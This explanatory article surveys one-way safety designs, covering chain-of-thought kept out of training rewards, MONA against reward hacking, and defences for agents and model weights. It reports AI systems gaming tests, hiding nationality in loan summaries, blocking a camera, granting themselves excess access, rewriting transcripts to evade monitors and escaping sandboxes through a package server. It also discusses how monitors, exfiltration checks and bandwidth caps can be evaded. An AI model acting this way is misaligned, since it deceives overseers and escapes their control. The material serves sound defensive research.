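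This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors could be far from independent, because a neural network answers every question with the same weights. If it learned one false rule, such as "flattery never harms anyone", it might make thousands of these errors together.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that under clearly stated conditions the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small. The paper itself is more cautious, giving requirements for converting raw text into "someone claimed X" statements but no finished method, and leaving tests of its assumptions about language to future work. The safety argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or groups of interacting predictors.

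The argument does not cover prompt injection either, although Bengio and colleagues expect the design to give some protection. Scientist AI would record a planted command as text found on a web page, which gives it no reason to obey.

### Putting the predictor in a loop

The most practical objection is that people will turn an answering system into an agent. A short program could query Scientist AI about what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to the next query, and repeat. The predictor would still store nothing between queries, but the program would supply both memory and the ability to act.

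*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that this could happen, deliberately or by accident, and notes that people can make an ordinary language model pursue goals in the same way. Developers already build agents by connecting language models to tools, so they would very likely try the same with Scientist AI.

Bengio and his colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to check each question and answer, and blocking those that are too risky. They add that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and international treaties. The check works only while someone responsible controls access to the model, because anyone with their own copy could run it without the check. The 2026 paper states that a system built around the predictor may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, and it leaves the safety of such systems to future work.

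The reader who commented on the 2025 paper went further and argued that the line between agents and non-agents is too sharp. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier if people only read its ratings, but it becomes a player if another program plays the top-rated move. Another commenter replied that danger is a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards results in the world, especially over long periods and with rapid feedback, and Scientist AI's training would do none of this.

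That reply gives a reason to prefer Scientist AI even inside a loop, because any goals should come from the surrounding program, where people can read them. But being able to read the goals doesn't make the plans safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that asking for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even without a reward. If the program asks for the plan most likely to succeed, the predictor may correctly answer with one that stops people from interfering.

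## Keeping a model's reasoning out of its training reward

A counterfactual oracle's score does not depend on how readers react to its answers. Some language model developers apply a similar rule to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Staff and monitoring software may read this reasoning, but nothing they see in it may affect the model's reward in training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring output more likely. The grader can be ordinary code, such as a set of tests for a program, or another language model that reads the attempt. Developers call each attempt an episode or a trajectory.

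A model's reasoning is worth reading because models often write down what they are about to do. OpenAI's *Chain of thought monitoring* describes agents that had to make a program pass its tests. A monitor that could see their reasoning and actions was very good at flagging attempts to get around the tests. OpenAI's researchers also found in 2025 that rewarding models for clean-looking reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing.

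### Which paths the rule allows

Suppose a model has to repair a program and writes in its reasoning that it will tamper with the tests instead.

| Path | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the reasoning to the answer | Yes | The model reasons in order to answer better |
| From the answer and actions to the grader, and from the score to the weights | Yes | This is how the model learns the task |
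| From the reasoning to a monitor, and from the monitor to staff | Yes | Staff need to know about the tampering |
| From the reasoning to the grader | No | The model could learn to write reasoning that scores well |
| From the monitor to the reward | No | The model could learn to write reasoning that avoids alerts |

The rule is a form of noninterference. Write c for the reasoning and y for everything else the model produces, including its actions. For any two pieces of reasoning c and c′,

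reward(c, y) = reward(c′, y).

The same answer and actions must earn the same reward whatever reasoning came before them.

If the tampering shows up only in the reasoning, the grader gives full marks to an attempt that staff know was dishonest. Staff can repair the task so that the trick stops working, but if they delete the attempt from the training data because of its reasoning, the reasoning has affected training.

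### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, recommends that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The guidelines are partly a statement of intent, since OpenAI calls such cases "an aspirational north star", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

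OpenAI also evaluates a model's monitorability during training and again before deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Anthropic has a similar policy. It states in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that it does not train against monitoring that uses a model's reasoning or internal activations, with two exceptions, one of which was a mistake. The other concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. The examples came from earlier models, and filters that could read the reasoning had screened some of them.

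### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

A technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic traced these episodes to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

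Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases in which Anthropic exposed reasoning to graders. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid the practice. With Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

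Redwood's post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built software to detect this kind of exposure, scanned its past training runs, and found it had made the same mistake. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

These mistakes are easy to make when many teams build training tasks separately, which is how Redwood guesses that Anthropic's came about. It suggests two checks. Someone can inspect a random sample of what the graders receive. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a sample of 100 misses all of them with probability

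0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

so this check would almost certainly have caught the larger error. If only 0.01% are faulty, the same sample finds one less than 1% of the time. The other check is to alter the reasoning in a recorded episode, leave everything else alone, and see whether the reward changes. This tests the equation above directly, and software can run it on a very large number of episodes. Redwood estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable process.

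### How much the exposure mattered

Anthropic doesn't know how much its error affected Mythos Preview, but thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. It found that the model solves mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaces its reasoning, so the model doesn't seem to rely on a code hidden in the exact wording, at least in mathematics. But a paraphrase test can't detect what the reasoning leaves out, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture.

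To check for damage, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference. It also found that monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Redwood's review concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the exposure would otherwise have caused.

Its remaining worry is about rare events in a very large training run. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those. The share of all trajectories involved is

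0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. (The review prints this product as ten times larger.) Neither of OpenAI's measurements would pick up something so rare, but over enough episodes the model might still learn to stop mentioning the subject. Redwood puts the chance that the exposure suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put training pressure on the reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any of its released models had. It detected little change, but it measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions of bad goals might respond to training at a different rate. Redwood expects that a model affected in this way would still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning if it tried to carry one out. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

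Redwood adds that OpenAI's published evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of reporting it selectively. Outsiders are now getting somewhat more access. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One assessor, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

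### How training on answers changes the reasoning

Training on a grader's scores can change a model's reasoning even when the grader has no access to that reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) calls this feedback spillover, which takes two forms.

Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. If a grader marks down answers that express doubt, training adjusts the weights to make expressions of doubt less likely, and the model may also stop writing down its doubts in its reasoning.

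Conditional spillover happens because the answer depends on the reasoning before it. When an attempt scores well, training usually makes the whole attempt more likely, including the reasoning. If confident reasoning tends to lead to confident answers, and the grader prefers confident answers, training reinforces confident reasoning too.

The noninterference equation holds in both cases because the reward depends only on the answer and actions. It constrains what can affect the grader's score, but not how the training software uses that score.

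Experimental evidence on how serious this is remains mixed. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to make biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by the applicant's nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning. The researchers describe the work as incomplete. It is evidence that a model's reasoning can leave out a rule learned from rewards, but a model that already explained its decisions poorly before this training would give the same result.

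At a much larger scale, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that, on average, reinforcement learning did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's later tests found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than its predecessor's, though comparing two finished models can't establish that spillover was the cause.

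Redwood thinks spillover may well matter more than the accidental exposures, and warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning. Its post on Anthropic includes a guess that Claude models put noticeably less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. The suggested reason is that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between the chain of thought and the answer, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, which graders are supposed to read. New models can also pick up habits from older ones, because developers train them partly on the older models' text.

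A developer could stop parametric spillover by using separate weights for the reasoning and the answer, but conditional spillover would remain if the part that reasons still learned from the answer's score. Applying the reward only to the words of the answer would stop conditional spillover, but with shared weights, parametric spillover would continue. Doing both would stop both kinds, but the reasoning would then get no feedback on whether it leads to correct answers, which is the main feedback reinforcement learning is supposed to provide.

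OpenAI suggests a remedy that doesn't change training. Models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, so a developer can run a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a larger one with less. The two can be about equally capable, but the smaller one uses more computing power to answer, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring its reasoning about them also helps.

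### When staff retrain a model after reading its reasoning

Staff who read the reasoning will want to fix the problems they find, and their decisions create a return path for information. If they choose one of eight candidate models because its reasoning looks cleanest, the choice carries at most three bits. New training tasks written in response to a worrying transcript can carry far more.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors inform training indirectly in this way. To limit the effect, it uses separate material to detect a problem, develop a fix and train the model. When monitors or audits reveal a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that recreates it and develop the fix against that test. They don't train against the monitors and audits or use them to tune the fix. The training data comes from a third source that resembles neither the test nor the monitors and audits.

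For example, Anthropic staff noticed during early internal use that Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have. Anthropic added training tasks that penalise this behaviour, and deliberately didn't base them on the situations where staff had seen it. The tasks give no reward for finishing the job, because that could have taught the model to do the same thing less visibly. Anthropic chose to leave some other problems unfixed because it hadn't studied their causes enough.

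Anthropic also tested what might happen if a monitor's verdicts reached the model. It took transcripts in which a model had cheated and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make the cheating harder for the monitor to notice. With one attempt, the monitor still rated every case as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, Mythos Preview got about 40% of the cases below that threshold. The test doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra attempts. Anthropic calls the second set-up unrealistically adversarial because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor. The monitor's reliability therefore depends partly on Anthropic following that rule.

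### MONA and rewards that arrive later

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a one-way rule at a different point in training. It lets an overseer's opinion of each step become reward, but does not reward earlier steps for the results of later ones.

The method addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses step i to maximise

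rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …],

where each r is the reward for one step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. If an early step makes it easier to cheat later on, the later reward reinforces it, even if no overseer understands why the step was useful. MONA chooses step i to maximise only

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ.

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the step will help later. The overseer may predict the step's effects as far ahead as they like, but may not wait to see them before judging it.

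In one of the experiments, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader rewards the tests for being correct but doesn't check whether they cover the whole problem, and the program's reward is mostly the share of those tests it passes. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 1, and the model's program would pass all of the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because the total reward is 2 with them and 1.6 with thorough ones. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

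### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards in three environments. Two were language tasks that used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple simulated grid.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write good tests, then a program that passes them | Wrote trivial tests; scored well in training but badly on hidden tests | Scored lower in training but better on hidden tests |
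| Loan application | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary and used it to decide | Did not use nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one block into a hole that a camera watches | Blocked the camera, then pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always matched it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without information about nationality. It conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. When two applications differed only in whether the woman applying was Welsh or English, it described the English woman's finances more doubtfully.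 When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

An accident suggests that the monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid the information in the same way. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision was then enough to produce a hidden code. This supports the worry about spillover, although the model was writing a summary for its own later use rather than a free chain of thought.

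In the grid, the agent gains 1 point of reward for each block and loses 0.01 for each step. Blocking the camera's view therefore increases its total reward if the second block takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent learned to block the view once training took enough future steps into account.

### What may count as approval

The overseer's approval can carry information about results back into training. Farquhar and colleagues had a second model, which was not being trained, make the loan decision from each summary, and used the outcome as the approval score. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the second model through the tone of its summaries. The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether a step seems good, not on what happens when someone tries it.

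Relying on others' predictions can cause a similar problem. An overseer might ask a prediction market how well a summary will score. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high score, so the overseer would reward the trick without knowing about it.

MONA also leaves the model an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking now. A program that hard-codes the expected answer to each test would still score well, because that trick takes only one step. Developers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which could be hard with a very capable system. MONA removes only the incentive that this stage of training would create, so a model could still follow a long-term plan it learned elsewhere.

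### The cost in performance

A MONA model will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. This was an advantage in the coding task, where the measured reward was misleading, but when the measure is accurate, lower reward means worse performance. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved the move in advance, so MONA would have struggled to teach it.

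For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's models unless even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. They advise developers to improve their monitoring first. Their language experiments had only two steps, and in the coding task they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. These experiments provide little evidence about agents that work for hours, such as those that used OpenAI's package mirror as a message board, where a message might help only many steps later.

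Developers can also compromise by letting rewards flow back over a limited number of steps. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead tended to improve the agent's performance but also made it more likely to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, they could find a setting at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

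## One-way designs compared with air gaps, sandboxes, filters and trained resistance

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle customer support. The agent has to read emails from strangers, look up orders and sometimes issue refunds. The shop wants to prevent malicious emails from making the agent leak customers' addresses or give money away. The shop could use a one-way design or one of six common alternatives, most of which limit something other than the direction of data flow.

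### Air gaps

An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. People carry data in and out by hand, usually on USB sticks. As long as nobody adds a connection, outsiders can't reach the computer over a network, and software on it can't send anything out over one. An air gap therefore protects both secrecy and integrity against network attacks.

An air gap's trusted base consists mostly of people and the devices they carry. The Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian nuclear plant on a USB stick. ProjectSauron, malware discovered in 2016, used hidden areas of USB sticks to carry data out of isolated computers. Unlike a data diode, a USB stick can carry data in both directions. Researchers have also made isolated computers signal to nearby receivers through sound, heat and radio waves, though an attacker would first need to install malware on the computer.

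Staff have to install updates and inspect incoming files by hand. A law firm might accept this to run a language model on confidential documents. The shop couldn't, because its agent has to answer email.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach on the machine where it runs. A container gives the program its own view of the machine's files and processes but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the rest of the machine.

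A sandbox, whether a container or a virtual machine, should prevent code inside it from reading or changing anything outside, except through connections the operator provides. A container depends on the whole shared kernel to enforce this, while a virtual machine depends on the hypervisor and the hardware, which usually present a smaller attack surface.

Sandboxes are useful when an agent writes and runs its own code, because a mistake can damage only the sandbox. They use some memory and take time to start, and the operator has to supply any tools the agent needs. But sandboxes don't control what passes through the connections the operator provides. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server that OpenAI had connected to their sandboxes. The shop's agent could run in a flawless virtual machine and still email a customer's address to a stranger.

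### Lists of allowed destinations

A firewall or proxy can block all traffic except to listed destinations. This prevents an agent from contacting an unlisted server directly, as long as the blocking software works and the agent has no other connection.

The trusted base also includes every service on the list. A code-hosting site is a useful source of documentation, but anyone can open an account there. If an agent can log in and post, it can send data to an attacker's account. A listed service may also forward requests elsewhere, as OpenAI's package server did.

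An allowlist controls which sites the agent can contact, but not which way information flows. To make the connection one-way, the operator also has to restrict what the agent can send. The list needs regular maintenance, and users lose access to any useful site that nobody has added.

### Filters and guards

A content filter inspects each message and blocks those that break a rule. Military networks have used a strict version, called a guard, since the late 1970s. A guard sits between two networks and may check a message's sender, recipient, secrecy label, file format and wording before passing it on. Its builders keep the part that checks messages small so they can show that it works.

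A guard can give an exact guarantee when the permitted messages have a simple form. If the shop's agent may send its warehouse only an eight-digit order number, ordinary code can reject everything else. The agent can still send the wrong number, and each number can carry up to log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 26.6 bits of hidden information.

Free text is much harder to check, so developers often use another AI model as the filter. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) describes classifiers that read a model's input and output in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such filters make harmful output less likely but can't rule it out. Anthropic reports a moderate increase in computing costs and warns that the safeguards may occasionally affect legitimate requests.

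### Training models to resist attacks

Developers can also train a model on examples of prompt injection and reward it for ignoring the planted instructions. This places almost no burden on users, and it can help where a boundary can't. If a stranger's email tells the shop's agent to describe a faulty product as safe, no rule about where the agent can send data will stop the false description, but a well-trained model may ignore the instruction.

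Trained resistance makes the model part of the trusted base, and nobody can list all the texts it will resist. Filters that use AI models have the same weakness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Caps on outbound data

A data diode controls the direction of data flow but not the amount. A bandwidth cap lets data out but limits how much can leave per second or per day. AI companies are interested in caps mainly to protect model weights, which are very large files.

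Ryan Greenblatt argued for upload limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). If a server's only outgoing cable carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker with full control of the server still can't take more than that in a day. The trusted base can be very small, because a short program or the physical capacity of the cable can enforce the limit.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" caps on traffic leaving the systems that hold its model weights. The caps were among more than 100 security controls it introduced with Claude Opus 4, mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects to lower the caps until it would be very difficult for a thief to take the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of its network. The announcement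 doesn't include a figure for the caps. Anthropic says that introducing them also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to work out how data leaves its systems.

### How long a stolen model would take to leave

Let M be the size of the weights, R the daily cap, s the share of the cap that a thief can use, and k the factor by which the thief can shrink the file first. The time needed, in days, is

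T = M ÷ (k × R × s).

For a one-terabyte file (1,000 gigabytes) and a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses the whole cap and doesn't shrink the file needs

1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 days.

But a company can't set the cap below what its customers need. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces roughly a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte. A cap just high enough for this text would also let the weights out in about a day. A commenter put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes for each data centre, which gives a range of 2.4 hours to 10 days.

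Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could also make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller if willing to repair the model afterwards. Their evidence that a model remains usable at one-sixteenth of its size comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. For a much larger model, they compared the compressed weights with the originals but did not show that the repaired model worked well. The reduction would also be smaller if the company already stored its weights in a compact form.

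A thief who wants to avoid notice can't use the whole cap, because customers would stop getting answers. The table shows how much these assumptions matter for a one-terabyte file.

| What the thief does | Cap of 1,000 GB a day | Cap of 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the full file, using the whole cap | 1 day | 10 days |
| Shrinks the file 16 times, using the whole cap | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |
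| Sends the full file, using 1% of the cap | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Shrinks the file 16 times, using 1% of the cap | 6.25 days | 62.5 days |

The cap also has to apply to all copies of the weights combined. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each may send 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in one day instead of ten.

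A cap on outgoing data, like the NRL Pump, gives small files little protection. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* gives the example of a team that adapts a public model with a private add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. If the team's normal use requires a cap of 0.7 gigabytes a day, the add-on could leave in about 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes, so at 100 gigabytes a day it could leave in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

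### Lowering the cap by compressing text

Greenblatt suggested compressing a model's answers before they leave and expanding them on the other side, so that the company can lower the cap without cutting customers off. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict each next word and compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, or 9% with versions of the model adapted to particular subjects. At 9%, a company that sends a terabyte of text a day could use a cap of about 90 gigabytes. But both ends have to calculate exactly the same predictions, because a tiny rounding difference can ruin the rest of the message.

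The same paper also tests a much tighter limit. A small model, Claude Haiku, answers a problem and asks ten yes/no questions about its solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Opus can work out what Haiku will ask, so only its ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the protected system. This makes Opus an answer-only component with a very low cap on its output.

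Among problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, this method corrected 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the 72% comes from only 12 problems and Opus could see the correct solution when it answered the questions. On the easier tests, Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its work rather than from the ten bits.

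Greenblatt later commented that reasoning models had made AI models smaller, according to a review of his post. Smaller weights are quicker to steal. But a reasoning model does much of its work in text that customers never receive, so a company may need to send out less text for the same amount of computing.

### Looking for data hidden in ordinary answers

A company has to let answers out, and an attacker who controls the server can hide data in them through the choice of words. This is called steganography, and a cap alone can't distinguish it from normal use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a check that leaves much less room for hidden data:

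1. A gateway records each request and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of requests with the same model and seed.
3. The trusted server compares the two answers token by token and reports suspicious differences.

Untampered answers also differ sometimes because processors round numbers slightly differently. The check has to tolerate these differences, and an attacker can hide data among them. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data. At an original capacity of 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the attacker could compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, 200 days would become 12.5.

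The estimate assumes that the checking server and the records are secure, that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will rerun, and that data can't leave through timing or any other covert channel.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 method as an alarm that goes off at the first token rated dangerous. The alarm went off for nearly every honest series of 250 answers and missed every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed. The 2025 paper hadn't specified how to combine ratings over time, so this tested only one way to use the method.

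Their own method accumulates evidence over many answers. In its simplest form, a score starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The alarm goes off at 200, so four suspicious answers in a row would trigger it. The full method averages seven such scores and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the model, software and mix of requests stay the same.

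This method caught every attack made without knowledge of the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed did better. On one model, none of their attacks were detected within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking one terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can limit this channel but not close it.

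### Design patterns for agents

A cap on outbound data helps protect model weights because they are so large. It won't stop an agent that reads untrusted text from doing serious damage with a single payment or a few leaked words. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent around the principle that once it has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

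| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Using one result to decide the next step |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | Passing on details that don't fit the restricted form |
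| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text for a model that has them | Planning based on that text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles untrusted data, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it | Referring back to the removed text |

The shop could use map-reduce to sort its email. A separate copy of the model would read each message and return one of five categories, so a malicious email could end up in the wrong category but couldn't affect how the agent handled other customers' messages. For simple requests, such as sending a password reset link, an action selector would be enough.

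Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs, where the designer knows which abilities the agent doesn't need, and combining design patterns where necessary.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta (2025) offers a simpler test in *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

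- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers harmful actions that don't leak data, such as deleting a file.

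The shop's agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up private orders and issues refunds. The shop could have staff approve each refund, or split the work so the agent that issues refunds never reads the emails. The design patterns include several ways to make that split.

Having only two properties doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that reads public comments and edits a public website has no private data to leak, but a stranger's comment could still make it delete pages or publish false information. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so it can miss attacks that are stored in saved data and take effect in a later session, such as the false invoice in Girrens and Wang's example.

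### A boundary outside the agent

Software outside the agent can enforce these choices. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that the controls on what an agent does should be deterministic and separate from the agent. Amazon Web Services sells the products he uses as examples.

In his design, each agent runs in an isolated environment that blocks all network traffic except to one gateway. The gateway controls which tools the agent can use and checks every call against a written policy. If the policy limits a refund to the original price and allows only one refund per order, the shop can calculate the most it could lose without knowing about the latest prompt injection. Training and careful prompts still make the agent more useful, but the limit doesn't depend on them.

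The guarantee depends on how well the policy is written. Brooker's sample code allows refunds below $500, a looser rule than the one he describes in prose. Unless something else limited the number of refunds, a misled agent could issue many refunds of $499. He also notes that the tools must not have unexpected side effects, as OpenAI's package server did.

The main objection is that strict boundaries remove the flexibility people want from agents. People use an agent instead of an ordinary program because it can handle situations nobody planned for, but whoever writes a policy has to decide in advance what to allow. Brauchler describes a design in which the agent moves between states, each with its own small set of tools. Users don't know how the states connect, so they can get stuck in one that lacks the tool they need, and the design becomes hard to debug as it grows.

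Brooker proposes limiting the agent's actions but not its reasoning. This works well when a short rule can separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, as with refunds, but less well when the content of the action matters. For example, a policy can restrict who receives the shop's emails, but it can't detect bad advice to a customer in them. CaMeL and FIDES also complete fewer tasks than unrestricted agents.

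A sensible compromise is to put strict limits on the few actions that could cause serious harm and let the agent decide the rest. The shop might let its agent draft replies freely but have the gateway enforce the refund policy and restrict each reply to the customer who wrote in. The shop would still have to accept some bad replies.

### Combining approaches that fail for different reasons

Two defences are much better than one only if they fail in different circumstances. If each of two filters misses 5% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, both miss

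0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 5% still get through. Two filters built on similar language models may well share blind spots, and an attacker can search for wording that fools both. A filter combined with trained resistance has a similar weakness, because both depend on a model responding correctly to hostile text.

Some combinations avoid this problem:

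- **Trained resistance and an outside boundary.** If an email misleads the model, the gateway still blocks a forbidden refund. If the policy has a gap, the model may still refuse to exploit it.
- **A virtual machine and a separate network block.** An agent that escapes from its virtual machine still can't reach the internet if a firewall on another machine blocks the traffic. If the firewall ran on the same machine, one escape could defeat both.
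- **An inward data diode and a guard.** The diode stops secrets from leaving through the link, even if the guard admits a malicious document. The guard can reject some of the harmful content that the diode would let in.
- **A bandwidth cap and checks on answers.** The cap limits theft by an attacker who ignores the checks and sends data as fast as possible, while the checks make slow, hidden theft harder. Someone also has to respond to the alarm before the weights have gone.

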